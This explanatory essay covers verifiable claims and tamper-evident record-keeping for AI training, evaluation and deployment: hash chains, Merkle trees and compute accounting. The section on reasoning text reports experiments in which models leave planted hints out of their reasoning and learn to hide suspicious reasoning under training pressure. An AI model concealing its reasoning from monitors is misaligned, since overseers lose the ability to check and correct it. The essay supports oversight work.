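# Verifiable processes and lossless record-keeping for AI development and deployment

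## Claims about AI systems and the evidence for them

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems make claims about how they trained a model, how they tested it and what it does in use. Outsiders can seldom check these claims, because the evidence is on the companies' own computers. Verifiable processes and lossless record-keeping are two connected ways of making such claims checkable. A process is verifiable when it leaves enough evidence for an outsider to check afterwards what happened. A record is information about an event, stored at or near the time it happened. A record is lossless when a reader can use it to recover every event in a declared set exactly.

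Suppose a developer states that the model it now serves refused 98% of 500 dangerous requests in a test finished before release. To check this, an outsider would need to know which file "the model" refers to, when the test took place, what counted as a refusal, and whether there were other tests. The answers depend on how developers make and run a model.

### From training data to a running system

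A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers gather text, code and images, remove duplicates and unwanted material, and train the model on the rest. Training software feeds the model a batch of data, measures the error in its predictions of the next fragment of text, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this step many times and periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and often of the optimiser's state (the extra data that lets training resume from that point).

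Data preparation and training can leave a detailed record. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that developers record the source, collection method and licence of each part of the data, the filtering rules, the version of the dataset used for training, settings sufficient to reproduce the run, and the approval to start it. Developers would keep this information in an audit trail, a time-ordered record that links technical events to the people who decided or approved them. The trail would be tamper-evident, meaning that a later change or deletion would be detectable.

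A newly trained model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on sample conversations and on rankings of better and worse answers. They often use a reward model, a second model that has learned to score answers as human raters would. Developers can keep the sample conversations, the rankings and the reward model as files. Each round of fine-tuning also produces new checkpoints, so "the model" could refer to any of several closely related models.

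In an evaluation, the developer sends the model a set of inputs and scores the outputs. The model runs in a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, context handling and limits on attempts. The same weights can score differently in another harness. A second run in the same harness can also produce different answers, because most services pick each word partly at random. A full trace of an evaluation would include the inputs, the settings, every answer and every score.

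To deploy a model, the developer loads its weights onto many machines, writes standing instructions for it, and usually places filters before and after it to block certain requests or answers. Staff can change any of these without changing the weights. Many products are now agents, in which the model can call tools to search the web, run code or send email. The log of one agent run, with its instructions, reasoning text, tool calls and tool outputs, is called a transcript. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's settings show only what it could do. Finding out what it did therefore requires the transcript.

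Developers already produce much of this material during their normal work, but keep it in different places. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank's reviewers want to know which version of the model was live, which prompt templates and settings were active, and who approved the release. They would have to piece this together from experiment trackers, software-release logs, configuration files and email threads.

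### Prover, verifier and their tools

The prover is the party that makes a claim, and the verifier is the party that checks it. For the refusal claim, the prover is the developer, and the verifier might be a regulator, a customer or a hired auditor. Evidence is anything the verifier can inspect that makes the claim more or less likely to be true, such as a log, a file or a repeated run. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and defence also insist on a written argument that explains how the evidence supports the claim. A log with 490 entries marked "refused" is evidence, but the argument must also establish that the log belongs to the right model. That step can fail even if every entry is authentic.

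Verifiers lean on three tools from cryptography. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, the same file always gives the same result, and in practice nobody can find two different files with the same hash. Two parties can thus find out whether they hold the same checkpoint by comparing 64 characters, and neither has to show the other the weights. (Hashes can also link the entries of a log into a chain, so that later edits show.)

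A digital signature shows who vouches for a file, but not whether its contents are true. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. The signer computes a short value from the file and the secret key, and anyone with the public key can use that value to check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file.

The third tool, a commitment, is a published value that fixes some data now so that the owner can reveal it later but cannot swap it. In a common construction the prover draws a long random string *r*, joins it to the data *m*, and publishes the hash

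c = H(r ‖ m).

To open the commitment, the prover reveals *r* and *m*, and the verifier recomputes *c*. Without the random string, the hash would not hide the developer's test result, because anyone could hash all 501 possible results, from 0 to 500 refusals, and see which one matched.

### Where the idea comes from

Commitments entered the debate about automated decisions through a law-review article, *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), about computers that approve loans, pick taxpayers for audit and grant visas. Legal scholars had mostly asked for transparency, by which they meant publishing source code. *Accountable Algorithms* argues that most people cannot read source code and that even experts struggle to predict from it what a program will do. With machine learning, the code shows only the learning method, because the rule that decides the case comes from the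 data. Publishing the code can also do harm, for instance by helping tax cheats avoid an audit. A person who has read the published rule still cannot tell whether it was applied to their case.

They aimed for a narrower property, procedural regularity, which means that the decision-maker announces a set of rules and applies them consistently in each case. The decision-maker publishes one commitment to the rule, one to the inputs of a case and one to the outcome. It then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a computation was done correctly without revealing anything else about the secret inputs. The public learns that the committed rule, applied to the committed inputs, gives the committed outcome, and a court can later order the decision-maker to open the commitments.

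Kroll and colleagues used the example of the lottery through which the United States grants 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Programming errors and lax management had led the State Department to announce wrong results in the 2012 lottery. Nobody could repeat a draw, because the software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, and the department could not publish the entries without violating applicants' privacy. Kroll and colleagues proposed that the department commit to its code in advance, commit to the applications, get part of the random starting value from outsiders, and prove that the announced winners follow from the code, the applications and that value.

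They acknowledged that these methods have limits. A prover can commit to meaningless data or lose the string that opens the commitment. The verifier then knows that something is wrong but not what, although a court may presume that missing evidence was unfavorable to the prover. An operator could add fake applicants to the lottery before committing to the list, and ruling that out requires further methods, which they borrow from research on secure voting. A proof that software matches its specification does not show that the specification is lawful or sensible.

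*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) is a much broader report that came out of a workshop Kroll attended in San Francisco in April 2019. AI companies were publishing ethics principles at the time, but outsiders had no way to compare these with the companies' conduct. Brundage and colleagues asked developers to make verifiable claims instead, defined as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear", and described ten mechanisms that would help them do so.

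Four of the ten mechanisms are institutional: third-party audits, red teaming (people attack a system to find its flaws), bounties for anyone who reports bias or safety problems, and sharing information about incidents. The software mechanisms are audit trails, research into how models arrive at their outputs, and machine-learning methods that protect private data. The hardware mechanisms are secure chips, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and computing power for academics, without which few people outside industry could test the industry's claims. OpenAI, which had co-authors on the report, announced that it would look to adopt several of the mechanisms.

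The report said bluntly that AI systems lacked traceable logs of the steps people had taken to define the problem and to design, build and run the system. Developers could already produce code histories, training logs and model outputs, but they had no standard for which audit trails to keep, such as nuclear power and other industries have in IEC 61508, a basic standard for functional safety. Six years later, that gap is closing slowly. According to Zhao and colleagues, an international standard on logging for AI systems had reached its final draft by September 2026. They also observe that the drafts open to inspection specify what developers should record but not which records would settle a particular claim.

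Both works treat records as a means to accountability, a relation in which an actor must explain its conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Better records may not bring that relation about. Brundage and colleagues warned that people harmed by a false claim may lack the power to have anything done about it.

### Six claims in one sentence

The refusal claim looks like a single statement of fact. It contains at least six:

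1. The developer tested the same model that it now serves.
2. The test ended before release.
3. The 500 answers came from that model under the stated settings.
4. The developer left out no run.
5. The scoring was right.
6. The 500 requests represent the dangerous requests that real users send.

Matching hashes are strong evidence that the developer tested the weights it now serves, provided the verifier has some assurance about which file is running. But the system people use also includes instructions, filters and tools. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask for a run record to support the claim that a deployed agent is the documented one. The record's identifiers for the model, the tool definitions and every control must match those in force. Deployed software has differed from the approved version in elections. Many American jurisdictions require certified voting software, but Kroll and colleagues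 report that officials have often run updated, uncertified versions under pressure to add functions or fix bugs. AI companies face the same kind of pressure to update their services.

Timing is the easiest part to prove. If the developer publishes a commitment to its results somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper or the government's official gazette (as Kroll and colleagues suggest), the results must have existed by that date. However, the developer could have committed to several sets of results and opened only the best.

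A transcript is easy to edit, so the prover needs stronger evidence to show that the answers came from the stated model under the stated settings, such as a repeat of the run, a proof of the computation, or a signed attestation from the chip that performed it.

Omitted runs are harder to detect, since an unrecorded run leaves no trace in the remaining files. They can also change the reported result considerably. If a model refuses each of 500 requests with a probability of 97%, independently of the others, it will refuse at least 490 in about 11% of runs. A developer who runs the test five times and reports only the best result has about a 46% chance of reporting such a score, even though every record it hands over is genuine.

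Scoring answers can require judgment, because a model may decline a request in its first sentence and give half the instructions in its second. The verifier therefore needs the answers, the scores and the rule that connects them. The verifier also needs to know how exact the reported figure is meant to be, because any count from 488 to 492 out of 500 rounds to 98%.

A log of the test cannot show whether the 500 requests represent real use, because that depends on facts outside the test. More generally, Brundage and colleagues noted that narrow properties are easier to verify than broad ones, but society mostly cares about the broad ones. A reader of the refusal claim wants to know whether the model is safe, and test records give the least support to the part of the claim closest to that question.

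### Verifiable, verified and true

A claim is verifiable if someone could check it. Zhao and colleagues, who prefer the word "auditable", adapt their test from assurance engagements, in which a professional checks a statement against suitable criteria. Before anyone reaches a verdict, the claim must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" fails this test, and so does the refusal claim as written. The developer could repair the refusal claim by giving the hash of the checkpoint, the harness and settings, the set of requests, the dates and number of runs, the definition of a refusal, and the party that holds the transcripts, and by stating that the claim holds if at least 490 answers meet the definition.

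A claim is verified once someone has checked the evidence and found that it supports the claim, but nothing guarantees that anyone will check. Brundage and colleagues note that consumers and policymakers may never demand it, and add that the burden should not fall on them. For claims that every action of an agent followed some policy, Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts: supported, contradicted and undecidable. In one of their invented cases, a firm must show that a person had approved an email, but it has lost the approval server's log for that hour in a storage migration. The surviving records don't show the approval, but it may well have existed, so the right verdict is undecidable, and a true claim can keep that verdict permanently.

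Verified claims can still mislead or turn out to be false. *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (2026), an audit of one company's agent software, describes a saving calculated from two documented counts. Anyone can confirm the arithmetic, but the result is only as good as the counts. In a less obvious case, Zhao and colleagues report a rerun of a benchmark, from the same research group, for methods that detect AI agents with more privileges than their task needs. The rerun reproduced the full output byte for byte, yet on one of the six data sources, a rule that looked only at the order of declarations scored a perfect 1.000. The scores on that source were exactly reproducible, but they reflected how the researchers had assembled the data. Similarly, a developer could prove that its model refused 490 of 500 requests, but all 500 could be requests that any model would refuse.

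## Complete records and what "lossless" means

Part of the refusal claim was that the developer had left out no run. A verifier can accept that part only if the developer's record is complete. Being lossless is not enough, because a record can exactly preserve every event it covers and still omit a relevant run.

### Lossless and complete

To keep a lossless record, the developer first declares the kinds of event it covers (every request sent through the harness, say) and the details to keep for each (the text, the settings, the time). Let *e* be the sequence of such events that happened, and *r* = *f*(*e*) the stored record. The record is lossless if some procedure *g* recovers the events exactly:

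g(f(e)) = e for every possible sequence e.

A record is lossless if different histories always produce different records. Ordinary file compression is lossless, but rounding each score to a whole percentage is not, because several different counts of refusals all become 98%.

A record is complete if it leaves out no event that matters to the claim, including events nobody declared. Suppose the harness stores every request and answer exactly, but an engineer also runs the 500 requests from a separate script that calls the model directly, and gets 480 refusals. The harness log is still lossless because it contains every event in its declared set, but it is incomplete for the claim that there were no other runs. The developer could widen the declaration to "every call to this checkpoint" and log calls on the machines that hold the weights. That log would include the script's calls, but not calls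 to a copy of the weights that a colleague put on another machine.

A record can also be complete but lossy. A log with one line for every run, giving the date, the checkpoint's hash and the score, would show how many runs there were but preserve none of the answers. Developers therefore need to know which claims they want to support before they decide what to log.

### How records lose information

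Software logs only the events that pass through a point where someone has installed logging. Ojewale and colleagues call the code at these points emitters, and attach them to training scripts, release systems and servers. A job that runs without an emitter leaves no entry. Data from outside suppliers creates a similar gap. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that a supplier may change how it cleans its data, or a web crawler may change how it removes duplicates, without notice. Unless the developer records the state of the source on the day it takes the data, the change goes unrecorded. Developers can seldom repair such gaps later. A programmer who loses the log of a software build can usually compile the program again, but two training runs with the same recipe can give different weights. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that the original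 record is the only authoritative account of how a checkpoint was produced.

A record can also show that an event happened without keeping its full content. Developers truncate long outputs, summarise conversations and keep only a sample of requests. If a service stores a random 1% of its traffic, there is a 37% chance that it keeps none of 100 harmful exchanges. Storing a hash instead of a message also loses the content. Anyone who still has the message can use the hash to prove that it is the original, but nobody can recover the message from the hash.

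Agents can also lose information in a less familiar way. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around a long-running agent compacts its context by replacing older messages with a summary. Suppose a user tells an agent not to touch a certain file, the summary omits that instruction, and the agent deletes the file. If the log contained only the original messages, the deletion would look like disobedience, and if it contained only the summary, the user would seem never to have objected. The developer needs a record of both, and of when the summary replaced the messages.

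An entry can also be intact but impossible to interpret, because the record lacks the state of the system at the time. In an example from Cesarano and Monperrus, a service that looks up documents before it answers starts giving worse answers. During the same two weeks, its operators rebuilt the document index, tightened a filter and edited the model's standing instructions. A log of every answer will not help them find the cause unless each entry also records which versions of the index, filter and instructions were in use.

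A model's name may not be enough to identify its version. To save memory, developers often serve a copy with its weights stored at lower precision, and this copy can keep the original's name even though its answers sometimes differ. A hash of the weights file would distinguish the two, but a customer who uses the model over the internet never has the file to hash. The provider may also replace the model without notice and stop serving the old one. The customer's record is then missing the exact version used, which only the provider could have supplied.

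Recording the state that a developer controls takes little storage. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems, which depended on 11,508 software packages. A list of 32-byte hashes fixing the exact version of every package would take up less than 400 kilobytes.

### What an audit trail should hold

Ojewale and colleagues set out what developers should log at each stage, and put people's decisions on the same footing as technical events.

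| Stage | Technical entries | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Sources and licences of the data, filtering steps, dataset versions, training settings, evaluation results with script and benchmark versions | Approval to start, exceptions for particular data sources, choice of models to release and their licences |
| Choice of a base model | Exact name and version, where the team obtained it, limits on its use, the provider's documentation | Intended and excluded uses, the responsible owner, permission to proceed |
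| Adaptation and evaluation | Fine-tuning data, human feedback, reward models, versions of prompts, document indexes, tools and safety policies, test results and what the tests covered | Permission to use the data, who authorised release, for what purpose, with which conditions or waivers |
| Deployment | Which version went live, when and where, with which prompts, output settings, tools and filters | Who may change the system or roll it back, the decision to go live, limits such as a pilot group |
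| Operation | Amount of use, filter activity, repeated checks, signs of changed behaviour, incidents | Who assessed each incident, what they decided, what they must do next |

Decisions take three forms in this scheme. An approval authorises something, such as the use of a dataset or a wider release. A risk waiver permits a departure from normal controls for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a statement that something is true, such as that the tests were complete. Each entry records the person responsible, the reasons, the models or datasets concerned, any constraints, and the supporting documents.

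Every event has the same fields: an identifier, a time, the system and the actor, the type of event, the model, dataset and deployment involved, free-form details, and hashes that tie the entry to the one before it. For the bank's mortgage chatbot, the shared identifiers matter most, because reviewers could use them to find every event for that deployment, then put the events in order and see which prompt was live on the day of the complaint and who had approved it. A regulator or an industry could add its own rules. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a high-risk system might need an approval before any deployment, so that a deployment without one would be a visible gap.

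Their prototype, a small Python library, records technical events automatically once an engineer has added a few lines to a training script or a server. Staff have to enter decisions by hand through a command-line form. I expect the record of decisions to be less complete, because a manager who agrees to a waiver in conversation leaves no entry unless someone types it in.

The trail is also lossy by design. To protect privacy and limit volume, Ojewale and colleagues prefer descriptive data to raw text, and let operational entries hold hashes and redacted summaries that point to fuller logs under stricter access. They do not aim to preserve every minor setting. They describe a timeline whose links are all intact as "complete relative to the stored log", so an auditor cannot tell from an integrity check whether every event was logged.

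### What open projects have kept

A few projects have published far more of their records than commercial developers do. In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, along with a logbook in which the engineers on duty had noted hardware failures, restarts, and changes to the learning rate (the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights). A table of final settings would not have shown that people changed them during training.

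The Allen Institute for AI went further with its Olmo 3 models, releasing every intermediate checkpoint, the exact mix of training data and the larger pools behind it, the code for data processing, training and evaluation, and the training logs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) also describes a training run that departed from its plan. The learning rate of the model with 32 billion parameters, or weights, was due to fall to 0.00006 after 5.93 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The team stopped at 5.5 trillion, when the rate was 0.0000621. The difference is tiny, but someone who had only the planned schedule would get the final rate wrong.

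Marin, an open laboratory that began at Stanford University, tries to keep such a record and promises to document its code, data, experiments and mistakes in real time. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), its system logs the settings, code versions, datasets, measurements and output files of every step. These logs were useful in the summer of 2025, during a training run that one researcher mostly kept going alone. After about 70,000 steps, the model's error began to jump. The team tried several remedies, including rebuilding the optimiser's state, but none worked. The jumps stopped after the team added a normalisation step called QK-Norm to the model's design and continued training from the existing weights.

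The record includes the reasons as well as the changes. In Marin's report on the episode, the team admits it knew QK-Norm was a good idea but had thought it could do without it, since trial runs at other sizes had gone smoothly. Marin's retrospective on the whole run describes two more faults found during the final phase of training. A stored copy of a dataset contained material from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, and the data-shuffling method was defective. The team fixed both and ran the final phase again. Someone who saw only the finished model would have no reason to suspect that the design had changed or that the first version of the final phase had been discarded.

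A retrospective is weaker evidence than a log. Marin warns that its account of an earlier 8-billion-parameter model was written after the run and may contain minor inaccuracies. Readers can check such an account against the logs, but they still rely on the team's assurance that the logs are complete.

### Storing everything or storing enough to replay

The size of a lossless record depends heavily on which events the developer declares. The table assumes a long agent run and a model with 70 billion parameters. A hidden state is the list of numbers that one layer of the model passes to the next for each token. A checkpoint stores 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for the working weight, 4 for a more precise copy of it, and 8 for two running averages that the optimiser keeps.

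| What to keep | Assumptions | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the run | 5 million tokens, 4 bytes each | 20 MB |
| Hidden states of the same run | 80 layers, 8,192 numbers per layer and token, 2 bytes each | 6.55 TB |
| One checkpoint with optimiser state | 70 billion parameters, 14 bytes each | 0.98 TB |

The text takes up so little storage that developers can hardly cite cost as a reason to discard it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that storing the text for a month adds on the order of 0.01% to the cost of running a large model on it. At the paper's prices, and with its assumption of a fully busy chip, storing the hidden states for a month would cost about 125 times as much as processing the tokens, so it is cheaper to recompute them.

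Instead of storing everything, a developer can store what came from outside the computation and replay the rest. For an agent, that means storing the exact weights, the user's messages, the random seeds, and every tool output, since a web page may have changed before the replay. Baker and colleagues add the other requests in the same batch, because in some models requests that share a batch can affect one another's answers. Even with all these records, small numerical differences between machines can prevent the replay from matching the original exactly.

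The saving is even larger for training. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model was trained for about 690,000 steps of 8 million tokens each. At 14 bytes per parameter, its full state after every step would fill about 300 petabytes, while the 5.5 trillion tokens take up 22 terabytes. A developer who kept the data in order and one checkpoint every thousand steps would need about 330 terabytes and could recompute any of the steps in between.

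Replaying a run from its stored inputs requires the model's weights. If the developer deletes them, nobody can regenerate the outputs, but a stored transcript is still readable. For most agent runs, it therefore seems sensible to store the full text and recompute only the model's internal numbers.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a scheme for rival states, leaves this choice to the data centre operator. Devices on the network cables would hash all the traffic and give the verifier only the hashes. The verifier would later pick some hashes at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching data inside a secured environment, from storage or by reproducing it bit for bit. Sampling does less harm here than in the service that stored 1% of its traffic, because the operator commits to all the data before learning which part the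 verifier will ask for.

### Reasoning text as a record

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and storing this text takes only about 4 bytes a token. A lossless copy shows that the model produced those words, but not that they describe what led to the answer, even though the text looks like an ideal record of the decision.

Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 give reason to doubt that a model's reasoning text is a complete record of how it reached its answer. In a common design, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. Models often leave the hint out of their reasoning text even when it changes their answer. Some experiments also found that training a model to avoid suspicious reasoning can teach it to hide that reasoning and behave as before.

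The text still has value despite this evidence. Researchers have found that it is much more informative when a task is too hard for the model to solve without writing out intermediate steps, as is often true of the long tasks that worry safety researchers most. If a transcript shows that an agent planned to get round a restriction, an investigator has a strong lead, but the absence of such a plan is much less informative.

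Storing the hidden states would not solve this problem either. They contain everything the model computed, but researchers can so far interpret only parts of them. Ojewale and colleagues make the same point about audit trails in general, noting that a trail can establish the order of events without showing that one caused another.

Many customers receive only a summary of a model's reasoning because several providers withhold the full text, partly to stop competitors from training on it. Even if a customer stores every word they receive, their record of the model's output is lossy, and another model may have determined what was left out. In a dispute, the customer has to rely on the provider to have kept the original.

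### Finding omissions with an independent count

To find an omitted event, a verifier has to compare the record with a count from somewhere else. The simplest count is a sequence number. If a log skips from entry 416 to entry 418, entry 417 is missing. If someone cuts off the end of the log, a verifier can't detect it this way unless another party knows the last number. Sequence numbers also can't reveal an event that never received one.

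The other party to a transaction often keeps its own log, which can be used to check whether a developer's records are complete. When an agent sends an email, the mail server records it, and a provider that charges by the token counts the tokens. If a developer reports one test of 500 requests but paid for 2,500, it needs to account for the other 2,000. The comparison depends on the two counts being independent, so a second log on the developer's own servers adds little.

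For large projects, the most promising thing to count is the time that chips spent working. Baker and colleagues note that high-end AI chips are relatively specialised and take up a lot of space and power, while datasets and algorithms fit on a few disks. Their paper, from the research organisation RAND, is about how rival states could check each other's large AI projects, meaning those that use thousands of chips for months. The verifier has to establish that the chips were used as declared and that there were no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres.

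Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. Each layer could in principle be enough for verification on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. But they expect the technical layers to remain vulnerable until much more research is done, and they are unsure how well the human layers would work against a determined state.

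### A worked example in chip-hours

Compute accounting belongs to the sensor layer. The verifier measures how many chip-hours a data centre used, for instance with electricity meters on the servers, and works out how many the declared work can explain. In the simplest version from Baker and colleagues,

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation),

where utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into operations the model needs.

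The figures that Ettinger and colleagues published for Olmo 3 are detailed enough to try this out. The main phase of pretraining for the larger model took about 9.5 days on 512 chips and another 35 days on 1,024:

9.5 × 24 × 512 + 35 × 24 × 1,024 ≈ 976,900 chip-hours.

The declared work was 5.5 trillion tokens at a measured speed of 1,960 tokens per second per chip, which corresponds to a utilisation of about 41%:

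5.5 × 10¹² / (1,960 × 3,600) ≈ 779,500 chip-hours.

The declared tokens account for 80% of the time, leaving about 197,400 chip-hours unexplained. Ettinger and colleagues say the durations include restarts after crashes and other engineering problems that kept the run below full speed. The number of days is also approximate. But the same team trained its smaller, 7-billion-parameter model at 7,700 tokens per second per chip. At that speed, the unexplained time would be enough to train the smaller model on about 5.5 trillion tokens. An honest project can therefore have enough unexplained time for a second training run, and a verifier with only the totals could not tell whether one took place. Dated entries for every crash and restart would reduce the unexplained time.

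The result also depends on the assumed utilisation. A cautious verifier sets it high, because a developer who runs more efficiently than assumed could use the spare chip time undetected. At 50%, which Baker and colleagues describe as commonly achieved in training, the same tokens would account for only about 639,000 chip-hours, and an honest developer would have to explain the remaining 35%. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this risk of false alarms and suggest that the verifier could help the developer reach the assumed efficiency.

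They admit several other uncertainties:

- Utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software.
- Chips often repeat operations to avoid fetching stored results, so the number of operations performed can exceed the number the model needs.
- Power readings may only narrow a chip's activity down to a menu of possible workloads.
- A developer could inflate its declaration by claiming to have run a job more often than it did, or by submitting code with calculations that it never carried out. They consider the padded code harder to counter.

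Ordinary research also leaves gaps in the record. *LinMix* (2026), a paper on how to mix training data, reports about 34,000 chip-hours for the experiments it presents and about 51,000 for the whole project, including preliminary work and failed jobs. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026), which compares stages of training, also counts pilots and repeated runs that do not appear in the paper. A developer that logged only the runs it meant to publish could omit about a third of its compute without intending to deceive anyone. Failed and preliminary runs therefore belong in the record.

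Compute accounting can expose only large omissions. Suppose a developer secretly repeats the 500-request refusal test on a model with 70 billion parameters, at 2,000 tokens per request. On a chip that performs 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, this takes about 0.4 chip-hours. A verifier would need the logs of the machines that served the model to find the repeated test.

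## Records that show tampering

A developer that logs every run can still edit the log before a verifier sees it, and an ordinary file keeps no trace of its earlier versions. Tamper-evident logs use hashes to make such edits detectable. They work only if someone outside the developer's control holds at least one of the hashes.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it. For entries x₁, x₂ and so on, the logging software computes

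hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ xᵢ)

and stores each result beside its entry. The chain starts from a fixed value h₀, for which Ojewale and colleagues use the word "GENESIS".

Suppose a log of the refusal test has eight entries, and entry 6 gives the result as 480 refusals. An employee later changes 480 to 490. When a verifier recomputes the chain, the new h₆ does not match the stored one. To hide the change, the employee would have to replace h₆, h₇ and h₈, because each hash depends on the one before it. The chain would then be consistent again, and only someone who kept the old h₈ could detect the change.

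The employee could also delete entries 6 to 8, because the remaining five form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail. To detect tampering by an insider, the auditor also needs the last hash from a place the insider could not reach. The paper lists outside timestamping as a way to strengthen the log, but without it the log is of little use against an insider.

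Checking a single entry in a hash chain also requires a lot of data, because the verifier has to follow the chain from that entry to the end. According to *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009), the operator of a chain with 80 million events would have to send an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 megabytes, to prove that it contains a randomly chosen event. The paper's prototype, which uses a tree instead of a chain, needed about 3 kilobytes.

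### Merkle trees

Crosby and Wallach built on the Merkle tree, in which the software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. For the eight-entry log:

```
                  root
              /          \
         N1234            N5678
         /   \            /   \
      N12     N34      N56     N78
      / \     / \      / \     / \
    L1   L2 L3   L4  L5   L6 L7   L8
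```

L6 is the hash of entry 6, N56 is the hash of L5 and L6 together, and so on up the tree. Suppose a verifier already has the root and wants to know whether entry 6 is in the log. The developer hands over entry 6 and three hashes: L5, N78 and N1234. The verifier then computes

1. L6 = H(entry 6)
2. N56 = H(L5 ‖ L6)
3. N5678 = H(N56 ‖ N78)
4. root = H(N1234 ‖ N5678)

and compares the result with the root it holds. If the developer had changed 480 to 490, L6 would be different, and the developer would need to find two different inputs with the same hash to arrive at the old root. (Real systems put one prefix before entries and another before pairs of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.)

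Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, the proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

The developer has also shown the verifier only one of its eight entries. But L5 is the hash of a single entry, so if that entry is short and predictable, the developer must hash it together with a random string to keep it secret, as in a commitment.

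Crosby and Wallach added labels to the tree, which could help a developer show that there were no other runs. Suppose the developer labels each entry that records a test of the released checkpoint, and every hash above a labelled entry carries the label too. When a verifier asks for all the labelled entries, the developer can leave out branches that lack the label, and the verifier can still check that no labelled entry is missing. A developer who strips the label from a branch risks exposure whenever someone audits an entry in that branch. The proof covers only runs that someone logged and labelled correctly. Crosby and Wallach also use labels to let an operator delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else.

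### Checking that a log has only grown

The root changes whenever the log grows, so a reader who kept an old root needs a consistency proof, which shows that the developer has only added entries since. Suppose the reader saved the root H(N1234 ‖ N56) when the log had six entries. The log now has eight, and the developer sends N1234, N56 and N78. The reader uses the first two to recompute the old root and all three to compute the new one. If both match, the first six entries are unchanged. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes.

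Certificate Transparency applies these methods to website certificates, which tell a browser which cryptographic key belongs to which site. If an authority issues a certificate to the wrong party, that party can impersonate the site. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies a scheme in which authorities submit their certificates to public logs. A log that accepts a certificate returns a signed timestamp, which commits it to adding the certificate within a fixed delay. Anyone who holds the timestamp can later request an inclusion proof. If the log cannot supply one, the holder has signed evidence that the log did not meet this commitment.

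Because the logs do not detect bad certificates themselves, site owners, or monitors working for them, have to read the new entries and object. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will ever audit a root can freely alter the entries under it. A log kept by an AI developer would also need readers, and it is harder to say who they would be. Few outsiders could recognise a false entry about a training run, whereas a site owner can recognise a certificate they never requested.

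### Putting a date on an entry

A hash chain fixes the order of its entries but not their dates, because the time in each entry is only what the logging software wrote. To get a trusted timestamp, the developer sends a hash of the data to an outside service, which adds the time and signs both without seeing the data itself.

Crosby and Wallach describe a version in which the log's operator regularly publishes its latest root, for instance in a newspaper. A reader with Monday's and Tuesday's roots can check that an entry is in Tuesday's log and comes after the last entry in Monday's, so it was added after Monday's root was computed and before Tuesday's was. The document that the entry records may be older.

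The time between publications determines how much the operator can rewrite. With daily publication, the operator can change anything recorded since the last root without contradicting a published one. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) reports, based on industrial deployments, that grouping routine events makes outside publication 10 to 100 times cheaper, but it gives no measurements to support that range. It suggests publishing high-stakes events one at a time, such as the random assignment of patients in a clinical trial. Developers test models for release so rarely that they could publish a hash for each test at almost no cost.

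### One log, two versions

A consistency proof lets a reader compare only the roots that reader has seen, so a dishonest operator can keep two logs. Suppose a developer shows a regulator a log with a failed refusal test and a later successful one, and shows its customers a log with only the successful test. Both logs are append-only, both roots have valid signatures, and every proof checks out. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log operator can get around their audits in this way, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

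Kao proves a property called "non-equivocation", but that property does not rule out this attack. It means that two different sequences of entries cannot have the same final hash unless someone finds a collision. The developer's two logs have different final hashes, and each reader sees only one of them.

Readers can expose the attack by exchanging and comparing the signed roots they received. Two roots for the same number of entries should be identical. If they differ, the signatures make it hard for the operator to deny issuing both. Laurie and colleagues call this exchange "gossip" but do not define a method for it.

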